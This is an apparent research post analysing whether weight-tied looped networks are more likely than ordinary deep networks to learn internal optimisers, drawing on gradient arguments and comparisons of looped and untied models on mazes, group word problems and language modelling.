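Hubinger and colleagues name three sources of simplicity bias: penalties and constraints that engineers impose, an implicit tendency of neural networks to fit simple functions, and the limited size of the model. *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* disputes the support for each in a footnote. The 2018 study that Hubinger and colleagues cite for the implicit tendency concerns the relation between inputs and outputs, which can be simple even when the algorithm behind it is not. A lookup table and a search that give identical answers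 are equally simple by this measure. Limited size favours compact algorithms only if the network can express them compactly, and the author denies that untied networks can do this for loops. The author also doubts that sparse connections or weight decay (a penalty on large weights) would help a network implement a loop.

Weight sharing, which Hubinger and colleagues list alongside sparse connections, does make a loop compact, but the engineer imposes that saving before training begins. Every solution available to a tied network has the same small number of weights, whether the block runs a search, keeps a parity count or uses a step counter to do something different on each pass. The saving in storage therefore does not by itself make training favour the search.

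The remaining pressure comes from limited capacity. A small block cannot hold many specialised rules, so if the task is varied, it may have to apply a general procedure repeatedly to do well. Widening the block until it has as many weights as the untied stack would relieve much of that pressure, even though the weights would still be tied. Parameter-matched comparisons can therefore help separate the effect of sharing weights from the effect of having few of them. If any advantage in finding optimisers disappeared when the block became large, the small number of weights would explain it better than the sharing.

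### Whether each step pays for itself

The claim about coincidence fails if each step is useful as soon as one layer learns it. For example, each layer of a twelve-layer network might either pass on its state unchanged or run a step that halves the error. If the error starts at 1 and $k$ layers run the step, the final error is $2^{-k}$. Three such layers, anywhere in the stack, cut the error to one eighth even if the other nine pass on their state unchanged, and a fourth would halve it again.

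The gradient shows how such a network could get started. Let layer $i$ remove a fraction $a_i$ of the error it receives, so that the final error is

$$E=\prod_{i=1}^{12}(1-a_i).$$

If every $a_i$ begins at zero, raising any one of them lowers the error at a rate of 1. Gradient descent raises all twelve together, and here they stay equal without any tying. The layers learn the same step because the error depends on each $a_i$ in the same way.

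The gain from getting another layer to work shrinks as more layers work. Once three layers each halve the error, the gain is an eighth of what it was at the start, and after eleven layers it is 1/2,048. An untied network might therefore learn a few steps and then improve very slowly. A tied network that learns to halve the error does so on all twelve passes, which leaves 1/4,096 of the original error. In this example, tying makes a long procedure easier to complete, but an untied network has no trouble starting one.

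Weight decay can even encourage untied layers to split the error reduction between them. Suppose each $a_i$ is itself a weight and the penalty is the sum of their squares. One layer that removes seven eighths of the error has a penalty of 0.77. Three layers that each remove half of the remaining error reach the same final error with a total penalty of 0.75, and twelve layers that each remove about 16% reach it with 0.30. The penalty therefore favours many similar steps, even though it depends only on the size of the weights and not on how many are distinct.

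Real layers are much less independent than these. In the discussion under *why mesa optimization is less likely under gradient descent*, one commenter argues that gradient descent has an advantage over natural selection because it changes many weights at once, so it could assemble an algorithm of several parts before any part was useful alone. Someone asks in reply whether gradient descent doesn't also require every update to be beneficial, and at a much finer grain. The reply is closer to how gradient descent works. All the weights move together, but the training program recalculates the slope after every update. A layer can thus adapt to what other layers have just learned, as long as small changes along the way keep lowering the loss.

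Hubinger and colleagues call this condition reachability. They note that a large part of an optimisation algorithm may have to be in place before performance improves at all. In *kh's shortform*, kh compares training to water flowing downhill on a landscape whose height is the loss. Each solution has a drainage basin, the set of starting points from which training reaches it. A solution that needs two things built at once is like an isolated crater, while a solution that training can build in stages has valleys leading down to it. kh guesses, without proof, that the crater's basin is exponentially smaller.

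A single step of a search may be hard to learn because proposing alternative answers does harm if nothing scores them, and a scoring procedure is useless with only one answer to score. Weight tying helps only from the second step onward, because a tied network still has to learn one working step.

Some tasks give no credit for partial progress. Suppose an answer is right only if all twelve steps work, and each step works independently on a fraction $a$ of attempts. The success rate is then $a^{12}$. When $a$ is 0.1, improving one untied layer raises the success rate by only $10^{-11}$ per unit increase in that layer's fraction. A small improvement to the shared block has twelve times the effect, which is still negligible. In a maze, whether dead-end filling gets partial credit depends on the loss. If training scores every square, three rounds of filling get credit for three squares of a blind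 alley. If it scores only fully solved mazes, a maze with a blind alley twelve squares long gets no credit until the twelfth round.

Tying helps more when the training set includes easier problems, which can supply the missing credit. Suppose the training problems need anything from one to twelve steps, in equal numbers, and the steps begin at the first layer. Only one problem in twelve needs the twelfth layer of an untied network. The tied network uses its block an average of 6.5 times per problem, which is 78 times as often as the untied network needs its twelfth layer. The block can reuse what it learns from one-step problems on every pass through the hardest ones, while an untied network would have to learn it again in later layers. This is a large advantage in data, though a larger share of hard problems would narrow it.

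The difficulty of learning one step also depends on the optimiser. Replies under *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* argue that an attention layer is already close to a step of gradient descent on a regression problem, because fairly simple weight matrices turn it into one. Training might then find the step separately in each layer. One reply adds that most other optimisation algorithms could still be very hard to learn. As in the halving example, each step of gradient descent on a regression error usually helps without the others. Tying should therefore matter relatively little for learning gradient descent, and success there would tell us little about tree search.

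### How a shared weight adds up its gradients

Tying also changes the training updates. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed these updates in *DeepLoop* to train looped language models stably. Their analysis applies to any repeated block, although they were not looking for internal optimisers.

When a block runs $R$ times on a training example, each run makes its own contribution to the gradient, based on what would help at that point in the computation. An untied network applies each contribution to a different layer. A tied network adds all $R$ contributions, updates the shared weight with the sum, and uses the new value in every run. If the contributions align, the update's effect on the output grows with $R^2$, compared with $R$ for separate layers.

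In the halving example, each of the twelve visits initially contributes a push of 1. The shared $a$ receives the sum of these pushes, which can speed up learning at a small step size but increase the error at a large one. With a step size of 0.001, one update raises every untied $a_i$ to 0.001 and lowers the error to about 0.988. The same update raises the shared $a$ to 0.012 and lowers the error to about 0.865. With a step size of 0.2, the untied error falls to 0.07, but the shared $a$ jumps to 2.4. Each pass then multiplies the error by $-1.4$, and after twelve passes it has grown to about 57.

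A larger step size could give the untied network much of the same speed-up. Adam, a common training method for transformers, rescales each weight's gradient by its typical size, which would also remove much of the difference. But when different visits push a shared weight in opposite directions, their contributions cancel, which would not happen in separate layers and which rescaling cannot undo. Tying therefore favours changes that help on many visits over changes that help on only one.

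Li and colleagues measure agreement with a visit-alignment coefficient. For each part $j$ of the block, let $G_{r,j}$ be the update that visit $r$ would make if it had its own copy of the weights, and let $U_{r,j}$ describe how the final output responds to a change in the weights at that visit. If $g$ and $u$ are upper limits on the sizes of these two quantities, the coefficient is

$$\kappa_R=\max_j\frac{\left\lVert\sum_{r=1}^{R}U_{r,j}\right\rVert\,\left\lVert\sum_{r=1}^{R}G_{r,j}\right\rVert}{R\,u\,g}.$$

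When the contributions from all visits point in the same direction and have the maximum size, each sum is $R$ times as large as a single term, so $\kappa_R=R$. When their directions are unrelated, each sum grows only as $\sqrt{R}$, and $\kappa_R$ stays around 1, as if the layers were untied. If the contributions cancel, $\kappa_R$ can fall to zero. In the halving example, $\kappa_R$ is 12 at the start of training.

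A high coefficient would suggest that the visits benefit from the same changes, whatever the block computes. A parity counter could score high because it needs the same operation at every step, while a search that generates candidates on early passes and chooses between them on later ones could score lower. Summing gradients is thus a reason to expect repetition in tied networks, but it favours optimisation only where the repeated operation that solves the task is an optimising one.

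Li and colleagues prove limits on $\kappa_R$ but leave measuring it to future work. Their experiments give indirect evidence about it, through the conditions for stable training. At an effective depth of $N$, they multiply the carried state by $(2N)^p$ before adding a layer's result, and they multiply some of the block's starting weights by $(8N)^{-p}$. A larger $p$ makes each update smaller relative to the carried state. Their theory requires $p$ to be at least 1/4 if the visits are unrelated and at least 1/2 if they are fully aligned. For 36 effective layers, these minimum values multiply the carried state by 2.9 and 8.5 respectively.

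They tested seven values of $p$ in a small language model that ran its layers three times, with up to five random seeds for each value. At $p = 0.30$, none of the five runs learned more than the overall frequencies of words. Three of five did at 0.50, and all five did at 0.55 and 0.60. This is roughly what we would expect under strong alignment. But the runs lasted only about 2,700 updates, the transition was gradual, and they tested no untied networks, so something other than tying may explain the need for gentler updates. Measuring $\kappa_R$ directly during training would show whether the visits agree.

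## Shared and separate weights compared at equal depth

An early, broad comparison suggested that tied and untied networks of equal effective depth hardly differ after training. They should differ if summing gradients over many visits pushes a tied block towards repetition.

### Images and mazes

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained pairs of networks on four image datasets. The networks in each pair differed only in the middle, where one repeated a single module and the other stacked separate copies of it, each free to learn its own weights. The pairs included fully connected networks at effective depths of 3 to 10, convolutional networks at 4 to 8, and residual networks at 7 to 19.

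Recurrent and untied networks had nearly the same accuracy at each depth. At depth 15, a recurrent residual network with 12 million weights was almost exactly as accurate on CIFAR-10 as an untied one with 31 million. The accuracy of fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 did not rise steadily with depth, but it followed the same uneven pattern whether the depth came from new layers or from repetition. ResNet-18, a standard network, has about three times as many weights as its recurrent counterpart. On CIFAR-10, the recurrent network scored 94.0% and ResNet-18 scored 94.7%. On photographs of house numbers, the recurrent network scored 96.0% and ResNet-18 scored 95.5%.

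Mazes are a more relevant test here because a search could solve them. Schwarzschild and colleagues generated 60,000 mazes in each of three sizes, from 9×9 to 13×13, and trained residual networks with effective depths of 8 to 44 on each size separately. A maze counted as solved only if the network labelled every pixel correctly. Deeper networks generally did better, larger mazes were harder, and recurrent and untied networks of equal depth again performed almost identically.

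The wider receptive field of a deep network does not explain the whole gain from depth. Eight convolutions are enough for information to cross a small maze and twelve for a large one, yet accuracy kept rising beyond a depth of 20. Schwarzschild and colleagues also spread out the points that each filter samples, which widens the receptive field without adding layers. On small mazes, these networks still improved with depth:

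| Effective depth | Recurrent, % solved | Untied, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75.1 | 75.6 |
| 12 | 90.4 | 90.6 |
| 16 | 94.7 | 93.8 |
| 20 | 95.2 | 95.0 |

So the networks need the extra steps for something other than reach, and they benefit about equally whether the weights are shared or separate. But equal accuracy does not show that they use the steps in the same way. Because these mazes contain no closed loops, one network could fill in dead ends while the other compared route lengths, and both would score 95%. Mazes with two routes to the exit could distinguish these methods, because only a procedure that compares lengths would reliably pick the shorter route.

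Schwarzschild and colleagues trained probes on the activations of their image classifiers, after each of four residual blocks in the untied network and each of four passes of the shared block in the recurrent one. The probes' test accuracy rose from 81.6% to 90.6% through the untied network and from 82.3% to 90.3% through the recurrent one. The researchers also compared how pairs of networks represent the same pictures, using a similarity score that runs from zero to one. An eight-layer untied network scored 0.843 against its recurrent counterpart and 0.819 against a four-layer untied network.

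These measurements show that the two designs separate the classes at a similar rate, but many different algorithms could produce that rate. The similarity score is especially weak evidence about algorithms, since it hardly distinguishes an eight-layer network from one with half as many steps.

### A running product of shuffles

It is easier to find out which algorithm a loop has learned when every intermediate result of the task has a known right answer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained about 170 small transformers, many of them on group word problems. A group here is a set of operations in which doing any two in a row amounts to a single operation from the same set. The 24 ways of shuffling four cards form the group $S_4$. The 120 shuffles of five cards form $S_5$, and the 60 of these that an even number of swaps can produce form $A_5$.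 The network receives a sequence $g_1,\dots,g_n$ and, at every position $i$, must give the single operation equivalent to doing the first $i$ operations in order.

A transformer can do this in several ways. For $S_4$, it can use a shortcut whose number of layers does not grow with sequence length. For any of the groups, it can use a parallel scan, which combines neighbours in rounds, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. It can also work along the sequence from the start, extending the running product a little at each step.

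Zhang and colleagues distinguished these methods by decoding the network's answer after every loop and noting when it settled. If $\hat y_i^{\,t}$ is the answer at position $i$ after loop $t$, and $T$ is the last loop, the convergence time is

$$\tau(n,i)=\min\{k:\ \hat y_i^{\,t}=\hat y_i^{\,T}\ \text{for all } t\ge k\}.$$

Suppose that over seven loops the answers at one position are wrong, wrong, right, wrong, right, right, right. The convergence time is then 5, because the answer does not change from the fifth loop onwards. Zhang and colleagues computed convergence time only for sequences that the network solved, so that it would reflect how the network solves the task, not whether it does. They then measured how the slowest position's convergence time changes with $n$. It stays constant for a shortcut, grows with $\log n$ for a parallel scan, and grows in proportion to $n$ for serial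 computation. As a check, they trained networks on parity while revealing one more digit at each loop, which forces serial computation. The convergence time grew by exactly one loop per digit.

On $S_4$ and $A_5$, with the whole sequence visible from the start, every looped network that learned the task solved it serially. Each loop extended the correctly solved prefix by a constant number of positions, which Zhang and colleagues call $v$. They found this even for $S_4$, where a shortcut exists.

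The number of loops in training set the speed. If training gives a network $T_{\text{tr}}$ loops for sequences of length $n_{\text{tr}}$, then

$$v\approx\frac{n_{\text{tr}}}{T_{\text{tr}}}.$$

Zhang and colleagues call this the budget law. On $S_4$, networks with two loops per position advanced 0.51 positions per loop. The speed was 1.00 with one loop per position, 2.00 with one loop for every two positions, and 4.00 with one for every four. Across 23 networks, speed rose almost in proportion to demand, with an exponent of $0.98\pm0.04$, so the networks learned to finish roughly when the loops ran out. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a regularity, not proof that training prefers slow solutions, because they did not check whether faster solutions were equally easy to learn at the same setting.

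The law has three exceptions. Parity networks never went slower than about one to one and a half positions per loop, however many loops they had. On $A_5$, the speed reached only about 2.5 when training required 4. The third exception involves networks trained with $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+3$ loops, or eight loops for 32 shuffles. A parallel scan needs five rounds for that length, and Saunshi and colleagues' construction fits a round into one layer if the layer is wide enough, but some of these networks learned a serial method with a speed of about two. Eight loops took them only about halfway along the sequence, so they got many late positions wrong until Zhang and colleagues ran them for longer.

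A parallel scan also requires information about which positions to combine, and the networks in the main experiments had no explicit position labels. Networks given learned position labels still used a serial method.

To test whether the solved prefix was part of the mechanism, Zhang and colleagues patched the state at one position after one loop. The resulting error spread only to later positions that the prefix had not yet reached. The boundary between affected and unaffected positions moved at the speed $v$ that the researchers had measured separately. This is good evidence that later answers are computed from earlier ones in the order that the convergence times suggest.

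The networks stored their results differently. In most of those tested, overwriting a settled answer destroyed it permanently, but one $A_5$ network repaired such damage within a loop. When Zhang and colleagues moved the solved prefix from one sequence into a run on another, the $S_4$ network kept at least 97% of the transplanted answers, while the $A_5$ network restored 99% of the correct answers for the sequence it was processing. The $A_5$ network can recompute answers from its input without having an objective, so its recovery need not mean that it is pursuing a target.

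Like the parity counter, this mechanism extends a partial result without comparing candidates. It is therefore strong evidence that looped networks can learn a serial procedure, but only weak evidence about whether they learn to optimise.

Architecture alone did not determine the outcome either. Looped networks that could run the algorithm often failed to learn it, but changing the order of training helped. When Zhang and colleagues trained networks on $A_5$ from scratch with one loop per position, only 8 of 22 learned it, and most of the rest never got past the second position. But four networks that had already learned $A_5$ all kept the method when retrained with fewer loops, and ran it about twice as fast. No network learned $S_5$ under the ordinary schedule, but all ten did when training began with a long stage on pairs of shuffles, so that they learned to combine two before they had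 to chain many. Forcing serial work by revealing one shuffle per loop made $A_5$ impossible to learn.

### Why late steps reveal little

Researchers often study a loop by skipping one of its steps to see whether the output changes, or by comparing successive steps to see whether they do similar things. Zhang and colleagues prove that both methods are uninformative once the loop has reached a fixed point.

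If the state reaches a fixed point after loop $\tau^*$, skipping any later loop changes nothing. The later loops also all have the same activations and respond to small disturbances in the same way, so any comparison between them will show near-perfect agreement. This is true regardless of what happened before $\tau^*$.

Suppose two networks each run for twenty loops. One counts parity for eight loops and then idles. The other gets the answer by a shortcut in its first loop and idles for the rest. In both networks, the fifteenth and sixteenth loops are identical, and skipping the fifteenth has no effect. An experimenter who looked only at those loops would have no grounds to conclude that neither network works step by step, or that both merely refine an answer.

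Zhang and colleagues studied 64 looped networks that all solved parity or a binary-increment task perfectly at the training lengths. On longer inputs, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 100%. Fifty of the networks solved enough test examples to be included in the skipping test, and in all 50, skipping a single step preserved every correct answer. Measures of similarity between steps were also almost unrelated to success on longer inputs.

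Measurements of the early loops did much better. In three groups of sixteen networks, Zhang and colleagues recorded how much of a 32-item sequence the solved prefix covered in the normal number of loops. They tested how well this separated the networks that were more accurate on longer sequences from those that were less accurate, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.94 for $S_4$, 1.00 for $A_5$ and 0.84 for parity. A measure of whether the loop reaches the same end state from different starting states scored 0.60, 0.14 and 0.65.

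The same problem would apply to a search. If a loop compares candidates for six steps and then keeps the best one, its later steps look like those of a network that never searched. A test for optimisation in a loop therefore has to examine the steps where the answer is still changing.

### Twelve steps with one to twelve sets of weights

The experiments so far show what tied networks learn. To test whether they learn it because their weights are tied, Zhang and colleagues fixed the effective depth at 12 layers and varied the number of distinct sets of weights, cycling through the sets in order. With one set, the same layer runs 12 times. With three, a three-layer block runs four times. With 12, every layer has its own weights and the network is an ordinary transformer.

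They did this in two ways. At constant width, each extra set adds weights, so the untied network has about ten times as many as the tied one. In the parameter-matched version, they narrowed the layers to keep the total the same. The scores below are average accuracies per position on sequences of 64, which is twice the longest length in the standard training schedule:

| Group | Held fixed | 1 set | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 sets |
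|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S_4$ | Width | .21 | .27 | .30 | .30 | .32 | .26 |
| $S_4$ | Number of weights | .21 | .28 | .27 | .25 | .25 | .15 |
| $A_5$ | Width | .10 | .23 | .17 | .25 | .23 | .15 |
| $A_5$ | Number of weights | .10 | .15 | .05 | .05 | .05 | .05 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the parameter-matched rows that the networks need the inductive bias of reusing weights, both to learn $A_5$ at all and to extrapolate on $S_4$. The constant-width rows do not support this. In those rows, the fully untied network beats the fully tied one by five percentage points on both groups, and the intermediate networks do better still.

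Matching the number of weights also makes the layers narrower, which may be what hurts performance. The number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width, so twelve layers with the same total number of weights as one must each be about 3.5 times narrower. A layer 128 numbers wide, as in the study's smallest standard models, would shrink to about 37. This could matter, because in Zhang and colleagues' own experiments a looped network of width 128 failed to learn to combine two $S_5$ shuffles in 40,000 training steps, while one of width 256 learned in 6,500. An $A_5$ network that is too narrow to combine two shuffles will fail whether or not it reuses its layers.

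The three-set column supports the same conclusion. A network that runs a three-layer block four times is looped, since it uses each weight four times per input. It fails on $A_5$ when narrow and scores above the fully tied network when wide. A lack of repetition cannot easily explain the narrow network's failure.

The scores are also low. A network that solved only the first eleven positions of an $S_4$ sequence and guessed the rest would get about .21, the score of the fully tied network. On $A_5$, solving two positions and guessing the other 62 gives about .05, and solving five or six gives .10. The claim that tied networks learn $A_5$ in this comparison therefore rests on an average equivalent to solving five or six of the 64 positions. Each cell has only three random seeds, so one partly successful run could produce that average.

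The paper's text and table also disagree on the number of failures. According to the text, all nine runs with three or more sets of weights failed on $A_5$ in the parameter-matched version, but the table has four such cells with three seeds each, which makes twelve. Bad luck would be an unlikely explanation for either count if each run had the 8-in-22 chance of success that Zhang and colleagues found for tied networks in their main $A_5$ experiment. Nine straight failures would then happen about 1.7% of the time and twelve about 0.4%. But at the same success rate, all three runs in a single cell would fail about a quarter of the time, so small differences between neighbouring cells mean little.

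A bigger gap is the lack of direct evidence about which algorithm the untied networks use. Zhang and colleagues say that weight tying switches training from a parallel scan to a serial method. They measured the serial method in tied networks, but they report no convergence times or patching results for untied ones. Their evidence for the parallel scan is *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, a 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues, and the fact that their own untied networks also did badly at length 64. A low score on long sequences is consistent with a parallel scan, but also with a serial method that ran out of layers or a network that failed to learn much. The evidence that tying changes the algorithm therefore comes from comparing two studies with different training set-ups. Decoding the answer after each of the untied network's twelve layers would test the claim directly.

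### How much a loop is worth in a language model

Language models allow much larger comparisons, but no one knows the right intermediate answers, so researchers mostly measure how well the models predict text. They usually report the loss on text held back from training, measured in nats, where lower is better.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, kept effective depth at 20 layers and varied how many of those layers were repeats. Each model had two layers at the start and two at the end that ran once. The sixteen steps between them came from sixteen separate layers, or from a block of eight, four or two layers that ran two, four or eight times. At the same width, all four designs do nearly the same amount of computation per word. Schwethelm and colleagues trained 116 models and fitted one formula to all of them:

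$$L=E+A\,(N_{\text{once}}+r^{\varphi}N_{\text{rec}})^{-\alpha}+B\,D^{-\beta}.$$

$L$ is the loss, $D$ is the amount of training text, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text. $N_{\text{once}}$ counts the weights that run once, $N_{\text{rec}}$ counts those in the repeated block, and $r$ is the number of loops. The other letters are fitted constants. The exponent $\varphi$ measures how much repeating a block helps compared with adding separate blocks. If $\varphi$ were 1, running a block four times would lower the loss as much as having four separate blocks, and if it were 0, the repeats would not lower the loss.

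The fit gave $\varphi=0.46$, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53. Four loops of a block therefore count as

$$4^{0.46}\approx1.89$$

distinct blocks, although they take as much computation as four. Leaving out the small input-injection layer, the formula gives these values for the 20-layer designs:

| Loops | Layers in the block | Layers stored | Equivalent distinct layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
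| 2 | 8 | 12 | $4+1.38\times8\approx15.0$ |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | $4+1.89\times4\approx11.6$ |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | $4+2.60\times2\approx9.2$ |

Looping thus recovers part of what the model loses by storing fewer layers. In Schwethelm and colleagues' example, a four-loop model with 410 million weights predicts text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion. When each design used its best size for a given amount of training compute, the looped models still had higher loss, by 0.03 to 0.06 nats with two loops and 0.09 to 0.12 with eight.

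The exponent $\varphi$ of 0.46 depends on the training recipe. Some engineers save computation by calculating gradients only for the last few loops. When Schwethelm and colleagues did this for the last half of the loops, the loss fell because they could train on more text with the computation saved, but $\varphi$ dropped to 0.38. They suggest that the early loops got too weak a training signal. Carrying two parallel copies of the state between loops and learning how to mix them made each loop more useful, raising $\varphi$ to 0.65, although the ordinary model did not get the same improvement.

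$\varphi$ also measures capacity rather than method. Predicting text well depends heavily on remembered facts and phrases, which need storage. A looped model could predict worse because it has less storage, even if its loop ran a more general procedure than the separate layers did, and $\varphi$ would not show that difference in procedure.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues found a smaller disadvantage for tied weights in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026). They compared a model that runs its middle section twice with one that replaces the second run with a separate section that has its own weights. The two have equal depth and computation. At the smallest size, the tied model stores 8 blocks and the untied one 11. Chen and colleagues tuned each design separately and trained the models without repeating any text. To reach a given loss, the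 tied model needed about 8% more computation than the untied one at the smallest training budget and 6% more at a budget a hundred times larger.

This result is compatible with the larger penalties from sharing in Schwethelm and colleagues' models, which store a smaller fraction of the weights. Schwethelm and colleagues' two-loop model stores 12 layers of 20, or 60%, while Chen and colleagues' stores about 73%. Chen and colleagues also normalised the state and added the input back between passes in both of their models, which removes one difference between looped and ordinary transformers that is unrelated to sharing.

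Tying weights helped when training text was scarce. Chen and colleagues trained models for ten epochs on the same 100 million tokens, so that large models began to overfit. The best number of loops rose from about one to about seven as computation increased. Looped models matched the best loss of ordinary models with 2.2 times less computation, even with the ordinary models' weight decay tuned at each size. Extra passes with separate weights did not beat the single-pass model, so depth alone does not explain the gain. Chen and colleagues hypothesise that overfitting depends on how many weights a model stores rather than how many steps it runs.

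Sharing weights therefore does affect what training finds, favouring solutions that carry over to new text, but these need not involve a different procedure. Having fewer weights to memorise with would help whether the block searched, refined or simply recognised patterns. Chen and colleagues also decoded the single-epoch models' predictions after each block and found that tied and untied models approached their final prediction at the same depth. This gives no sign of different algorithms, though their criterion for closeness was loose and would miss many differences.

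### Reasoning and memorisation

If shared weights favour general procedures, looped models should do comparatively well on tasks where a procedure helps and comparatively badly on tasks where storing information helps. Saunshi and colleagues report this pattern after comparing each looped model with two untied models, one matched in parameters and the other in depth.

On synthetic tasks, most of the improvement came from depth rather than from separate weights. On adding 32 three-digit numbers, a one-layer transformer scored 0%, one layer looped twelve times scored 99.6%, and twelve separate layers scored 100%. On following a chain of 32 references back through a sequence of letters, one layer scored 49.0%, one layer looped six times scored 99.5%, and six separate layers scored 99.6%. On symbolic arithmetic problems in which each quantity depends on others, one layer looped eight times and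 eight separate layers both scored 73.2%.

As with the mazes, looped and deep models perform almost equally well on these tasks. The looped models do so with a small fraction of the weights, so the tasks need many steps but little storage. These results do not show that tying weights leads to a better procedure, or even a different one, because the untied models do about as well.

The results from language models are more suggestive. Saunshi and colleagues trained models with 24 effective layers on 250 billion tokens. The looped models predicted text and recalled facts less well than the 24-layer model with separate weights, but they came much closer to it on reasoning tasks and sometimes did better. Saunshi and colleagues attribute this to an inductive bias towards reasoning.

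They also tried a training penalty that encourages separate layers to resemble one another without making them equal. They report that it brought the same bias towards reasoning and did not make text prediction worse. The model keeps all its weights under this penalty, so if similarity between layers still improves reasoning, a shortage of storage cannot fully explain the bias.

Schwethelm and colleagues could not confirm the pattern. On mathematical word problems and simple reasoning tasks, their looped and ordinary models showed no consistent differences beyond the variation between runs. On knowledge and reading questions, the looped models did worse, but by less than in text prediction. Scale may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies, because small models may reason too poorly for a difference to show. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, Saunshi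 and colleagues' billion-weight model took about $1.5\times10^{21}$ operations to train, some 70 times as many as the largest of Schwethelm and colleagues' main runs and nearly four times as many as their largest extra run. The studies also used different training text, which may have contributed.

Even a confirmed advantage would not establish the mechanism behind it, since a model can be better at following references or working through equations without weighing alternatives.

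### What each comparison holds fixed

Two studies from 2026 report that looped language models outperform ordinary ones given the same amount of computation, which seems to contradict the results at equal depth. Both studies use mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. This design lets engineers add weights with little extra computation.

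In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a looped model with 20 billion weights, 2 billion of them active for each token, and an ordinary one with 30 billion, 3 billion active. The looped model trailed at first, but it overtook the ordinary one after about 600 billion tokens and was still ahead when the comparison ended at 800 billion. Gao and colleagues matched the time that each training step took on their hardware. Storing fewer layers freed enough memory to process larger batches at once, and they used the time saved to make the looped model larger. They estimate that it does about 1.42 times as much computation per token as the ordinary model. It is also wider and slightly deeper, with 27 layers that run twice against 48 that run once.

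That is a sensible way to choose which model to build, but it cannot isolate the effect of sharing weights. Gao and colleagues also compared multiplying the loops with multiplying the stored layers, and a gap remained between the two. They caution that this gap does not show that doubling the layers works better than doubling the loops, because their model with twice the layers used substantially more computation in practice.

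Their loop also runs each layer twice before moving to the next (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3), rather than running the whole block twice (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3). A search that proposes candidates in one layer and scores them in another can repeat that cycle only if the whole block repeats. Gains from repeating single layers are therefore poor evidence about that kind of search.

*SMELT* (2026) matches looped and ordinary models more strictly, with nearly equal computation per token, total weights, and memory for attention. The looped models run the middle half of their layers twice. Their layers are narrower to offset the extra computation, and have more experts to make up for the lost weights. In one example, the ordinary model has 12 layers of width 1,280 with 192 experts each, while the looped model has 12 layers of width 1,056 with 288 experts each and runs six of those layers twice. Looped models reached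 the same loss with 6.8% to 18.0% less computation, and the benefit was largest on computer code.

In that example, the looped model runs 18 layers and the ordinary one 12, so the headline comparison combines the effect of 50% more depth with those of weight sharing, narrower layers and extra experts. Separating these effects would require an unlooped model with 18 narrow layers and the same total number of weights. Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that depth accounts for part of the difference. When they made ordinary transformers deeper relative to their width, without sharing weights, the models needed about 8% less computation to reach the same loss.

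Most of the disagreement disappears when the studies are set out by what they equalised:

| Study | Equal | Different in the looped model | Result for looping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, constant width | Depth, width | Fewer weights | Slightly worse |
| Zhang and colleagues, matched weights | Depth, number of weights | Wider layers | Better |
| Schwethelm and colleagues | Depth, training computation | Fewer weights | Worse text prediction |
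| Chen and colleagues, fresh text | Depth, training computation | Fewer weights | Slightly worse |
| Saunshi and colleagues | Depth, computation | Fewer weights | Worse recall, similar reasoning |
| Gao and colleagues | Time per training step, training text | Fewer weights, more computation | Better after long training |
| *SMELT* | Computation, total weights, attention memory | More depth, narrower layers, more experts | Better |

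At equal depth and computation, a looped model that stores fewer weights predicts new text somewhat worse. It does better when wider layers, more steps or more experts make up for the weights it saves, so it can still be the better choice overall.

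## What is carried from one step to the next

Hubinger and colleagues argue, under the heading of statefulness, that a loop might favour optimisation because it keeps information between steps. An ordinary network has to complete its computation by the time it produces an output. This acts as a penalty on running time, which they expect to discourage search. A network that can save intermediate results and return to them has more time. Suppose a game-playing network has ten layers and a search for a good move takes 50. Without memory, the network restarts the search at every move and never finishes. If it can carry its partial results forward, it can finish after five moves, provided the results are still useful by then.

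"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) gives the example of a recurrent network, which passes activations from one time step to the next. A more extreme version, which the paper describes as completely hypothetical, would keep its state between separate runs of a task. The paper also predicts that recurrent networks will have a wider algorithmic range, meaning that training can choose from a larger set of algorithms.

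The argument is weaker for loops over depth, because an untied residual network also saves intermediate results in its residual stream, where later layers can read them. At an effective depth of 48, tied and untied networks both pass a state along 47 times and must produce an output after the same number of steps, so carrying a state cannot by itself explain a difference between them.

Weight-tied recurrence and added depth still differ in some ways. A tied block has to read what it wrote on the previous pass, so its input and output need compatible formats, whereas a separate layer only has to write something that later layers can read. A loop can also run for a variable number of steps, and a recurrent network can keep its state after producing an output, as game-playing agents do between moves.

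### Whether separate layers share a format

A shared format would matter to a search. If each round leaves the candidates and their scores where the next round expects them, one procedure can serve for every round. Plain untied layers have no need for such an arrangement. Take layers $g_1,\dots,g_L$ and any invertible matrices $Q_t$, with $Q_0$ and $Q_L$ equal to the identity. The layers

$$g'_t(h)=Q_t\,g_t(Q_{t-1}^{-1}h)$$

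give the same final output, but each state is now in a different code, $Q_t h_t$. In a loop, every $Q_t$ would have to be the same matrix, unless the block also kept track of the step.

Residual connections remove much of this freedom, even in untied networks, because a layer that switched to a new code would have to use some of its capacity to translate everything already in the state. Untied transformers may therefore develop much of the shared format without weight tying.

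Researchers had suggested something similar about image classifiers long before the current looped language models. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that successive layers refine estimates of the same features instead of computing entirely new ones. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) gave the idea a mathematical form in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*. If a layer adds a small correction $f(h)$ to the state $h$, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes by approximately

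$$\mathcal{L}(h+f(h))-\mathcal{L}(h)\approx\nabla\mathcal{L}(h)\cdot f(h).$$

Training encourages corrections in a direction that reduces the loss. In experiments, early layers mostly built new features and later layers mostly refined them.
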